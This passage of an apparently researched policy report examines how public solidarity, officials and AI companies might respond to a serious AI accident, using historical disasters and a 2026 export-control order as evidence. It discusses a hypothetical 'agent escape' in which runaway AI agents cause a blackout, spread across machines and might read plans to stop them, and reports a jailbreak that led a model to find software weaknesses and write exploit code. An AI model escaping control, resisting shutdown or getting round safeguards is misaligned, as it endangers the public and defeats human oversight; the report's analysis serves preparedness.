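| Summer 2020 | 77% thought it more divided than before the outbreak, 18% more united |
| October 2024 | 72% thought the pandemic had done more to drive the country apart than to bring it together |

The pollsters asked different questions, so the table shows the direction of change better than its size.

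The early unity was also shallow. More in Common found that 60 per cent of Americans thought people on their own political side should listen to others and compromise, almost the same share as in 2018. Morning Consult's *One Year and 400,000 Deaths* (2021) reports that in January 2020, before the emergency reached most Americans, 38 per cent of Democrats were already very concerned about the virus, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

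Broad agreement between Democrats and Republicans on the main response to the coronavirus lasted little more than a month. Pew Research Center's *A Year of U.S. Public Opinion on the Coronavirus Pandemic* reports that large majorities in both parties supported closing schools and restaurants in late March. By early April, 81 per cent of Democrats but only 51 per cent of Republicans worried more that states would lift restrictions too soon than too late, and by early May that gap had reached 40 points. The parties also grew further apart on how serious the virus was. In mid-March, 59 per cent of Democrats and 33 per cent of Republicans saw it as a major threat to the health of the population, and this 26-point gap grew to about 40 points by the summer and autumn.

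Other countries held together longer. In the summer of 2020, people in 12 other rich countries were more likely than Americans to say the virus had united their country, according to Courthouse News. By 2022, Axios (2022) reported, majorities in 15 of 19 countries thought the pandemic had left their country more divided, but 60 per cent of Swedes and most Singaporeans thought it had united theirs. Confidence in the government seems to matter. In South Korea, Hedgeye reported, 74 per cent of those who thought the government had done badly thought the country was more divided, compared with 29 per cent of those who thought it had done well. But people who already disliked the government may have given gloomier answers to both questions. Japan also doesn't fit the pattern, because many Japanese thought their country had handled the pandemic badly but few thought it had divided the country.

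### Is there such a thing as a natural disaster?

Critics object that the distinction between natural and human-made disasters is drawn too sharply. Poor planning can make someone responsible for the harm from almost any flood or earthquake. Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in 2005 because levees and floodwalls failed, and residents sued the Army engineers who had built them. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami caused a nuclear accident. Longmuir and Agyapong report that survivors there rated the government and the power company low on credibility, and that people who had lost trust in experts were more distressed.

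Human-made disasters can also unite people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, so many New Yorkers tried to help that they overwhelmed the relief organisations, according to *A Need to Help*. Most Americans blamed a foreign enemy, so they had little reason to quarrel with each other.

There is still some evidence that technological disasters are more stressful than natural ones. Picou and Martin cite a review of 177 studies that found this. They also found more intrusive stress in Cordova 17 years after the spill (an average score of 13.6) than in an Alabama town eight months after Hurricane Ivan (11.4), though the two towns had suffered different kinds of loss. But the origin of a disaster probably matters less than what follows from it. Communities are most at risk when the harm has no clear end, when people blame an organisation they still have to deal with, and when they must fight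 for compensation. Human-made disasters more often meet all these conditions, but a hurricane that breaks a badly built levee can meet them too.

### After an AI accident

What follows is inference from these cases. In the agent escape, people would see dark streets and closed shops but not the agents. When the power came back, they would have to take somebody's word that the agents were gone. In this respect, the accident would resemble Three Mile Island more than Halifax. If the developer put the same model back into service, the fear might return. *Mental health effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor restart* found that symptoms rose among mothers of young children after the plant's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985, although Oe and colleagues describe another study in which the restart made no difference.

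The developer, the power companies and the banks could also dispute the cause, each blaming the others' mistakes, and few outsiders could check the computer records. Large firms would have insurance and lawyers, while a shopkeeper who had given customers credit for a week might recover nothing.

The other examples would probably take different courses. The open-weight attack might keep people united for longer because the criminals would be a common enemy, at least until patients began to ask why their hospital had been so easy to attack. The market cascade looks the most damaging to solidarity of the four, because some traders would profit while other people lost their pensions, and experts might argue about the cause for years. In the targeting error, the victims and the people arguing about the cause would mostly live in different countries, which studies of single communities hardly cover.

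Cordova is a poor guide to how people would divide after a large AI accident. Its residents knew one another and depended on the same fishery, whereas the victims of such an accident would mostly be strangers living in many different places. They would have less reason to quarrel with neighbours and more opportunity to divide along existing political lines, as Americans did over COVID-19 in 2020. The United States was unusually divided over the pandemic, so other countries might stay united for longer.

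We can be fairly confident that solidarity would weaken within months, because it did after hurricanes, a flood and a pandemic. Distrust of AI companies and regulators would more likely than not last longer than distrust after a storm that did similar damage. This second judgement is much less secure, because the studies behind it cover only a handful of communities, mostly American, and cannot fully separate the effects of blame from those of loss. They also give no basis for predicting how many years the distrust would last. Marshall and colleagues recommend settling claims for damages outside court, which might shorten the distrust, but nobody knows whether Cordova would have recovered sooner if Exxon had paid in 1994.

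## How would officials behave in the first days?

Officials in past disasters have often expected the public to behave worse than it did. Some withheld information or moved rescuers to police work as a result, and some would probably do so again after a serious AI accident. Officials would also contradict one another because nobody would yet know what had happened. These two problems have usually occurred together in past cases, but they need different remedies. Teaching officials how crowds behave can correct a false fear, but they would also need to find out what the failed computer system was doing.

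### Elite panic and the anthrax letters

The idea of elite panic comes from the sociologists Clarke and Chess (2008), who propose three relationships between powerful people and panic in *Elites and Panic*. Elites may fear that the public will panic, and so withhold a warning. They may cause panic, for instance by giving alarming or contradictory orders. Or they may panic themselves and act in haste, out of proportion to the danger. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", which is fair, because they give examples of the three relationships but do not measure how common they are. They also use "panic" more loosely than Quarantelli, whose strict definition requires flight without regard for others and so would exclude an official who signs a foolish order at a desk.

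Clarke and Chess drew partly on their own research into the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) counts 22 cases and five deaths. Tommy Thompson, the federal health secretary, suggested early on that the first victim might have caught the disease by drinking from a stream. After a letter reached the Senate, the leaders of the House and the Senate disagreed about whether to close. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, complains that officials tested everything on Capitol Hill, even the police dogs, while neglecting the postal workers who had handled the letters. At the Brentwood sorting centre in Washington, which stayed open for days, four workers fell ill and two died.

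*Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism*, an account from the public health side, explains that officials relied on what they had seen in Florida and New York, where no postal workers had become ill. They were wrong about how easily anthrax spores could escape from a sealed envelope, not about the public, so the episode is not good evidence of a frightened elite protecting itself. The mistake still did lasting damage, and *In Their Own Words* (2005), based on focus groups with 36 Brentwood workers and seven Senate employees, found that their trust in public health agencies had eroded.

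Meanwhile, the public mostly asked questions. *Call-Tracking Data and the Public Health Response to Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax* (Mott, Treadwell and colleagues, 2002) reports that the emergency centre of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received 11,063 calls about the attacks in five weeks. Some 58 per cent were about vaccines, most of the rest were requests for general advice or questions about protective equipment, and only 8 per cent of all the calls needed investigation.

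Clarke and Chess's fieldwork on the 2001 anthrax attacks suggests that officials were confused at least as much as they were afraid. The fieldwork covered four places in New Jersey, according to START's *Effective Organizational Communication During Crises*. Chess and Clarke (2007), in *Facilitation of Risk Communication During the Anthrax Attacks of 2001*, found that conflict among agencies hindered communication with the people who most needed it, while trust between individual professionals helped. They warn that centralising control, the usual remedy for confusion, can stifle the improvisation that a crisis requires. O'Neill, Calia and colleagues, in *Miscommunication during the Anthrax Attacks*, examined why the media reported anthrax infections in a town that had none, and traced the error to failures in the organisations responsible for responding.

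### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began before dawn on 28 March 1979. The plant's owner played it down, and Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told reporters that morning that everything was under control. That afternoon, he said the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe.

On Friday a helicopter crew measured a high dose of radiation directly above one of the plant's vents. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's headquarters mistook it for a reading taken away from the site and recommended evacuating the area within ten miles. A county emergency director warned residents on the radio that an evacuation might be coming. Governor Richard Thornburgh, who could not get the recommendation confirmed, first told people within ten miles to stay indoors. Around midday he advised pregnant women and preschool children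 within five miles to leave. The Commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Over the weekend, Commission staff warned that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, then found they had miscalculated.

Thornburgh's advice to leave covered roughly 3,400 people, but about 144,000 left from within fifteen miles of the plant. In a survey for the Commission, most of the households that left cited confusing information as one reason.

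Officials therefore did cause people to flee, but this was not panic in Quarantelli's sense. Families packed their cars and went to stay with relatives, which is reasonable when experts disagree about a nearby reactor. There is also little sign that the governor held back on evacuation because he doubted the public would stay calm. He later explained that evacuation had its own dangers, particularly for hospital patients and the elderly. The main problem was that several offices with poor information were all giving advice at once.

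### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck on Monday 29 August 2005 and knocked out telephones and police radios across much of New Orleans, so officials had little information except rumours and television reports. Looting did occur, and on Wednesday evening Mayor Ray Nagin moved about 1,500 police officers from search and rescue to stopping it, while people were still trapped in flooded houses. The next day Governor Kathleen Blanco warned looters that the National Guard troops arriving in the city had served in Iraq and knew how to shoot to kill. Nagin and his police chief, Eddie Compass, later said on television that people had been killed and raped in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter.

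Most of this was false. The authorities recovered six bodies from the Superdome, and none was a murder victim. Compass later said he had thought his information was credible. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) found that the media greatly exaggerated the lawlessness, first presenting it as civil unrest and later as something like urban warfare. Because reporters quoted officials and officials watched the news, each group had reason to think the other had confirmed the story.

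The 2019 review *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* blames the coercive response to Hurricane Katrina for "many more deaths". That is hard to establish, because many of the dead drowned when the levees broke, before police were reassigned from rescue work, and no one can know how many people those officers would otherwise have saved. Some of the harm is easier to trace. On 4 September 2005, police answering a radio call about officers under fire at the Danziger Bridge shot six unarmed people, killing two.

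### The Fukushima forecasts

Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, for predicting where the wind would carry radiation from a damaged nuclear plant. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, its operators had no measurements of how much radiation was escaping from Fukushima Daiichi, so they ran the system on an assumed amount. The maps it produced could suggest the direction of the plume but not the dose anybody would receive.

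Government offices had these maps within days, and the science ministry passed forecasts to the American military on 14 March. The Japanese public did not see one until 23 March. By then thousands of people from the town of Namie had fled north-west to a district under the plume. The government apologised in May. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) treats this as a typical case of fear of panic putting residents in danger, because the government gave that fear as its reason for the delay.

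It is the best evidence for elite panic of all these cases, but fear of public panic is also a more flattering excuse for officials to give than having mislaid the maps. The prime minister's office said the forecasts had not reached it. The two main official inquiries disagreed about the maps' value. Parliament's investigators thought them too uncertain to base an evacuation on, while the government's committee thought they could have helped residents choose which way to go. Uncertainty alone does not explain the delay, however, because officials thought the forecasts good enough to share with a foreign army.

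### Other explanations

Officials can behave in all these ways without fearing the public. They may not know the answer, as at Brentwood. It may be unclear whose job it is to speak, as it was at Three Mile Island. Checking and approving a statement takes time even in a well-run office. An agency's lawyers may also advise silence because an early admission could be used in a later lawsuit. This motive is plausible, but there is less evidence of it in the four cases than of the others. Officials may also conceal an accident to protect their government's reputation, as Soviet officials did after Chernobyl.

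Officials who appear to panic may also be exploiting the crisis. During the swine flu outbreak of 2009, the Egyptian government ordered the slaughter of every pig in the country, against medical advice. In Reason's *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't*, Jesse Walker asks whether a Muslim government was reacting blindly or using the outbreak as an excuse to ruin Christian pig farmers. He suspects that much of what looks like elite panic is opportunism.

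In *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003), the sociologist Kathleen Tierney argues that disaster myths revived after the attacks of 11 September because they suited organisations that wanted a larger part in managing domestic crises. These included the intelligence and defence establishment, security think tanks and the information technology industry. The myths imply that the public is fragile, and so that experts should plan for it rather than with it. Tierney adds that these organisations generally did not know the research on how people behave in disasters, so they may have been sincere. Her argument establishes that they had a motive, but outsiders often can't tell whether an agency is asking for more power because it wants it or because it needs it.

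Few researchers have checked how much belief in public panic changes what responders do. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues found 21 studies, of which 13 were theoretical or conceptual. Only one tested the connection, by comparing people who believed disaster myths, including police officers and stewards, with people who did not, and it measured which strategies they preferred rather than what they did in an emergency. The review also included only sources that describe how myths influence decisions, so it was unlikely to find cases in which officials believed the myths but still behaved sensibly. It is well established that many emergency professionals expect panic. This expectation probably leads to deaths regularly, but the evidence for that consists mostly of a few notorious cases.

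### The export-control order of June 2026

The American government has already had to make one hurried decision about a frontier AI model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from both models and did not specify the danger. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

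The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July.

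Officials had some good reasons to hurry. Three days after a powerful hacking tool went on sale, a company with close ties to Anthropic told them that the tool's safeguards could fail. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Officials could also reverse a suspension, but perhaps not the damage from a successful attack on a power grid. Even Adam Conner, a critic, concedes in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration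 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Some evidence suggests the order was an overreach. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reports that all of them could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed little capability from attackers. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. It was also already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by celebrating that the Pentagon had thrown the company out.

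The legal basis was also shaky. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. Someone who types a question to a model on an American server never receives the model, so it is doubtful that anything has been exported. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority more plausible, but objects that the letter set no standard that Anthropic or anyone else could meet.

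The speed of the order is easier to defend than its form. Officials who believe that a weapon is loose should not wait for a committee, but they could have told the company what they feared and what would satisfy them. The US government has not published most of the evidence needed to judge whether their belief was justified. Nothing public suggests that they feared the population would panic, so if this was elite panic, the officials themselves were panicking. Because no large harm had occurred, the episode shows how the government reacts to an alarm and is only indirect evidence of how it would react to an accident.

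The events that followed fit Tierney's argument fairly well. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration approved a general release in July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the government had still not published its framework for such models, so outsiders did not know which ones it covered. That same month, as Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, the Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that export controls could restrain AI companies, which meant recommending an emergency measure as a general means of discipline.

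### Decisions in an outage

In the agent escape, officials would face harder choices with less information, and what follows is inference from the cases above.

Officials would first have to decide what to disclose. By the first evening they might suspect that AI agents had caused the blackout without being sure, and naming the wrong company or a foreign state could do serious damage. Some secrecy would be sensible because agents still at large might read a public account of the plan to stop them, a risk that did not exist at Fukushima. Officials would also have more reason than usual to fear the public's reaction. Panic is a poor reason to withhold a radiation map, but a careless remark about one bank's records could start a bank run. Saying nothing would not prevent a run either, because people would guess at what was wrong. Officials would do better to say early what they know, what they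 don't know and when they will speak again, and to guarantee deposits in the same announcement. Judging by past disasters, some would instead offer reassurance that they had to withdraw by the following day.

Officials would probably also worry about looting and send police to guard shops and banks. The looting during New York's 1977 blackout suggests that sending a modest number would be prudent. It would be a mistake to do what Mayor Ray Nagin did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, when he moved police from search and rescue to stopping looters. In a week without power, that would mean taking officers and soldiers away from helping people who could not leave their homes.

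Deciding what to shut down would be just as difficult. If the developer switched off the model everywhere, hospitals and firms that relied on it would lose it during the emergency, and so might the engineers trying to repair the grid. In June Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, and a developer that had lost control of its agents might find it equally hard to separate the runaway copies from the rest. A shutdown would also not stop copies already running on other people's machines. But the agents could spread while officials hesitated, so officials would have to act before they knew whether a shutdown would work.

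Officials would also need the authority to order a shutdown. Export controls would be a poor tool because they apply to foreigners, and an attack on American power stations by agents running on American servers might not involve any. The June order cut off every user only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. CyberScoop warns that the problem will not be so simple to fix, and the bill would help in an emergency only if it had already become law and somebody had practised using it.

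Without clear power to order a shutdown, officials would probably have to telephone the developer and ask for one. A frightened company might well agree within minutes. But the power companies, the banks and the other affected countries would each have their own regulators, which could make the wider response harder to coordinate. At Three Mile Island, a misread measurement and confusion among a handful of offices were enough to cause tens of thousands of people to evacuate.

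## How would AI companies behave?

A company whose AI system caused a serious accident would probably disclose what others were bound to find out, dispute the rest, point to somebody else's mistakes and lobby over the law that followed. It is harder to predict whether its rivals would join it in a common safety body. American nuclear operators built such a body after Three Mile Island, and it seems to have worked. Chemical companies built one after the Bhopal disaster, but it did much less for safety in its early years. The main difference was that nuclear operators could be punished for ignoring the rules.

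### Disclosing, hiding and blaming

Suppose disclosing a fault would cost a company $100 million in damages and lost sales, while hiding it would cost $300 million if someone found out and nothing otherwise. A company that cared only about money would hide the fault if it thought the chance of discovery was below one in three. Conscience and the risk that employees will talk also influence real managers, but this calculation explains why a firm might disclose only the failures that outsiders are likely to notice.

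Liability gives a company a reason to be less candid, but it need not stop the company from learning. Exxon overhauled its safety management while it was still fighting the lawsuits over its Alaskan oil spill, according to the national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

Companies sometimes benefit from being open about an accident. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites research in which companies that gave information freely after an accident suffered less for it. The usual example is Johnson & Johnson, which recalled some 31 million bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982 after somebody put cyanide in capsules and killed seven people around Chicago. Customers soon came back. But Johnson & Johnson was plainly the victim of a crime, so it had little to confess. In the open-weight attack, the developer would claim to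 be a victim too, and its critics would reply that it had given the criminals their weapon.

Companies can shift blame most easily when several of them contributed to the failure. In May 2010, executives of BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which had all worked on the well that blew out, blamed one another before the US Senate. Palantir similarly responded to questions about the Minab strike by saying that it was not responsible for the underlying data. A company can also spread the blame across its whole industry. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, the company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." An AI developer could likewise say that its rivals' models would have done the same thing. That might well be true, and investigators would need to know it, but it would not excuse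 the developer.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had a fair defence for the collision, because another driver had started it, but it had none for the dragging.

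Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, within one day and again within ten. Neither report mentioned the dragging, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, and Cruise corrected the omission only the following month. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, staff tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but poor internet connections interfered, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm also blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in the Northern District of California that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

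California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million. Cruise also had to meet the regulator every quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). In the criminal case, prosecutors deferred the charge for three years in return for another $500,000.

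Two million dollars is small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise, and losing the permits hurt far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition, so the accident was not the only cause. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, kept its permits throughout. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, and by October it was selling more than 150,000 rides a week across its cities.

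If the comparison holds, the developer in the agent escape would be in a similar position to Cruise. A blackout would be impossible to hide, but the company could hide facts that outsiders could learn only from its staff and records, such as whether the agents had tried to get out before, or how many hours passed between the first alarm and the first call to the authorities. The temptation to hide such facts would be greatest on the first day, when the company would be unsure what had happened and its lawyers would be urging it to say little.

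### When rivals suffer too

Waymo gained from Cruise's disgrace because regulators and passengers could tell the two companies apart. Outsiders often can't tell companies apart, and then one company's failure can hurt its rivals. Barnett and King recount a study of car recalls in which General Motors' shares lost more than Ford's or Chrysler's when one of those two companies recalled its cars.

Their own study covers 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations differed from what was expected over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. After Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1 per cent, roughly the average loss over the whole period for the companies that had the accidents.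 The effect on other firms became negligible after the industry launched a joint safety programme in 1989. Accidents explain only a tiny part of the movement in share prices, but the pattern held up under a range of statistical checks. It suggests that after a major disaster, investors treat later accidents as evidence about the whole industry.

AI developers may already be close to that state. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which only 26 per cent of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban it. The companies disagree about how to calm people down. Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026) contrasts Anthropic, which stresses the dangers, with Google's Sundar Pichai, who presents AI as a gradual extension of familiar products. After a limited accident,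 each company would probably try to do what Waymo did and let its rival take the punishment. After something as large as the agent escape, few voters would care whose agents were responsible, so the companies would have a common interest in preventing another.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

In October 1979, the President's commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. Officials recalled that each utility had until then behaved like an "island unto itself".

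INPO inspected nuclear plants and embarrassed the executives whose plants did badly. As the oil spill commission described the system around 2010, a team of about 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two writing and reviewing the report. INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

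*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how this kind of self-regulation transformed nuclear safety. The title echoes a remark by INPO's founding chairman that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Another meltdown anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country, so each utility had a strong interest in how the others ran theirs.

The operators' own mutual insurer charged plants with good INPO grades lower premiums, and would probably have dropped any utility that left INPO. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, argues that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, had also made the operators insurers of one another, since each had to contribute to the damages from an accident at any other plant. This did give them a financial stake in each other's safety, but in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident. So the fear of losing the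 whole business was probably a much stronger motive.

INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains, and the NRC continued its own inspections. But a utility that defied INPO risked attracting the NRC's attention. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy the inspectors. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, which convinced the industry that INPO mattered.

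American plants did become safer, with automatic emergency shutdowns falling sharply over the following three decades. INPO's contribution is uncertain, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and there was no comparable group of plants outside INPO. Peer inspectors can also miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

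The system also depended on secrecy. INPO argued that utilities would stop being candid if the public could read its reports. GAO found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Success can also encourage an industry to ask for less supervision. In 2017, the nuclear industry proposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with self-assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*.

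### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry faced the same kind of threat after Bhopal. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 its trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

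The codes specified which procedures companies should have, but not how much they should cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They collected reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and about 160 in 1996.

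Responsible Care's members were dirtier than comparable firms at the start and improved more slowly, though the evidence for slower improvement is uncertain. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it was unlikely to detect an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would have made them look worse. The safest reading is that the programme did not make its members clean up faster than other firms. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the same years, so outsiders could easily have credited Responsible Care.

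Together with the share-price study, this suggests that Responsible Care protected chemical companies from one another's accidents without making its members reduce pollution any faster. Its members gave thousands of plant tours and its association spent millions on advertising, and both probably reassured people. Later, however, King reported in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

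### Planning for the day after

AI companies have started to prepare for the political reaction to an accident. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what the public and politicians might do after a catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry thought it would come within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of possibilities, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

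The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November elections and then quickly try to shut AI down. They expected the attempt to run into trouble because Congress understands the technology poorly, the economy depends on building data centres, and nobody can withdraw the open-weight models already released. The companies prepared mainly by racing to educate members of Congress. Executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after the first disaster.

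Some of this is sensible. Developers know things about their models that officials don't, and a law Congress wrote in two weeks without them could easily be bad. But when companies tell legislators what is practical, they also influence what legislators consider requiring. For years, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby, resisted a rule that would have made offshore operators show that they had a complete safety management system. The US government imposed such a rule in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon exploded and almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach.

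A voluntary scheme can also lead regulators to hold off on new rules. When political opposition blocked rules on toxic coal ash, American electric utilities offered their own "Action Plan", and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

Curi's article relies largely on unnamed insiders, and it describes intentions that companies may abandon in a real emergency. Companies that agree today on educating Congress might each lobby for a law that hurts their competitors more than themselves.

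### The industry they most resemble

INPO is the model that frontier developers would have most reason to copy, although they like the comparison with nuclear power less than their critics do. The table compares the industries at the time of their accidents with frontier AI in 2026, and its last column is a judgement.

| | Nuclear, 1979 | Chemicals, 1984 | Offshore oil, 2010 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
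|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | A few dozen | More than a thousand | Many, from giants to small explorers | A handful, plus makers of open-weight models |
| Competition | Weak | Strong | Strong | Very strong |
| Technology | A few known designs at fixed sites | Very varied | Changing, often secret | Changing fast, mostly secret |
| Permission the government can withdraw | Operating licence | No single licence | Federal lease | None with a settled legal basis |

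The offshore oil industry is the closest match to AI. The oil spill commission thought oil companies could learn from INPO but would find it hard to copy. They were less cohesive than the nuclear operators, used more varied technology, feared giving secrets to competitors and worried about breaking competition law. Most of this applies at least as strongly to AI developers. Utilities lost nothing by lending engineers to plants in other states, but an AI company that let a rival's staff inspect its newest model might lose its lead.

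AI developers have an advantage over the oil companies because so few of them build the most capable models that their chief executives could meet in one small room, as the utilities' chief executives did. Their disadvantage is that the government controls the seabed and can make oil companies join a safety body before drilling there, but has no equally clear power over AI developers.

After the Gulf spill, the oil industry created a joint safety centre in 2011 but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute. Left to themselves, AI developers would probably respond to a serious accident by founding a similar body, with good engineers, voluntary standards and close ties to the industry's lobbyists. It might spread useful knowledge quickly, but it would be unlikely to discipline a leading member unless a regulator or an insurer was ready to act on its findings. It would also have no power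 over the maker of an open-weight model who declined to join.

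## Who would be blamed?

Blame for a serious AI accident would depend only partly on who caused it. The government, its opponents and the companies involved would each promote the account that suited them, and few voters could check the computer records. If a person and a machine had both made mistakes, the person would probably get more than a fair share of the blame. The companies behind the machine would still suffer, and so might their rivals. If people died and the culprit seemed to be foreign, many voters would want their government to retaliate.

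### How officials avoid blame

In *The Blame Game* (2010), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes three strategies officials use to avoid blame. Presentation means influencing how people see a failure, through excuses, spin or silence. Delegation, which Hood calls the agency strategy, means giving a risky task to a contractor or a separate public body, which then has to answer for it. The policy strategy means choosing policies that reduce the risk of blame, such as fixed procedures that leave officials little discretion and let them say later that they followed the rules. A health minister who buys an AI system to rank patients for surgery could use all three. The contract could make the supplier responsible for errors, hospitals could be required to follow the ranking, and if a patient died after a bad ranking, the minister could reply that doctors used to make more mistakes.

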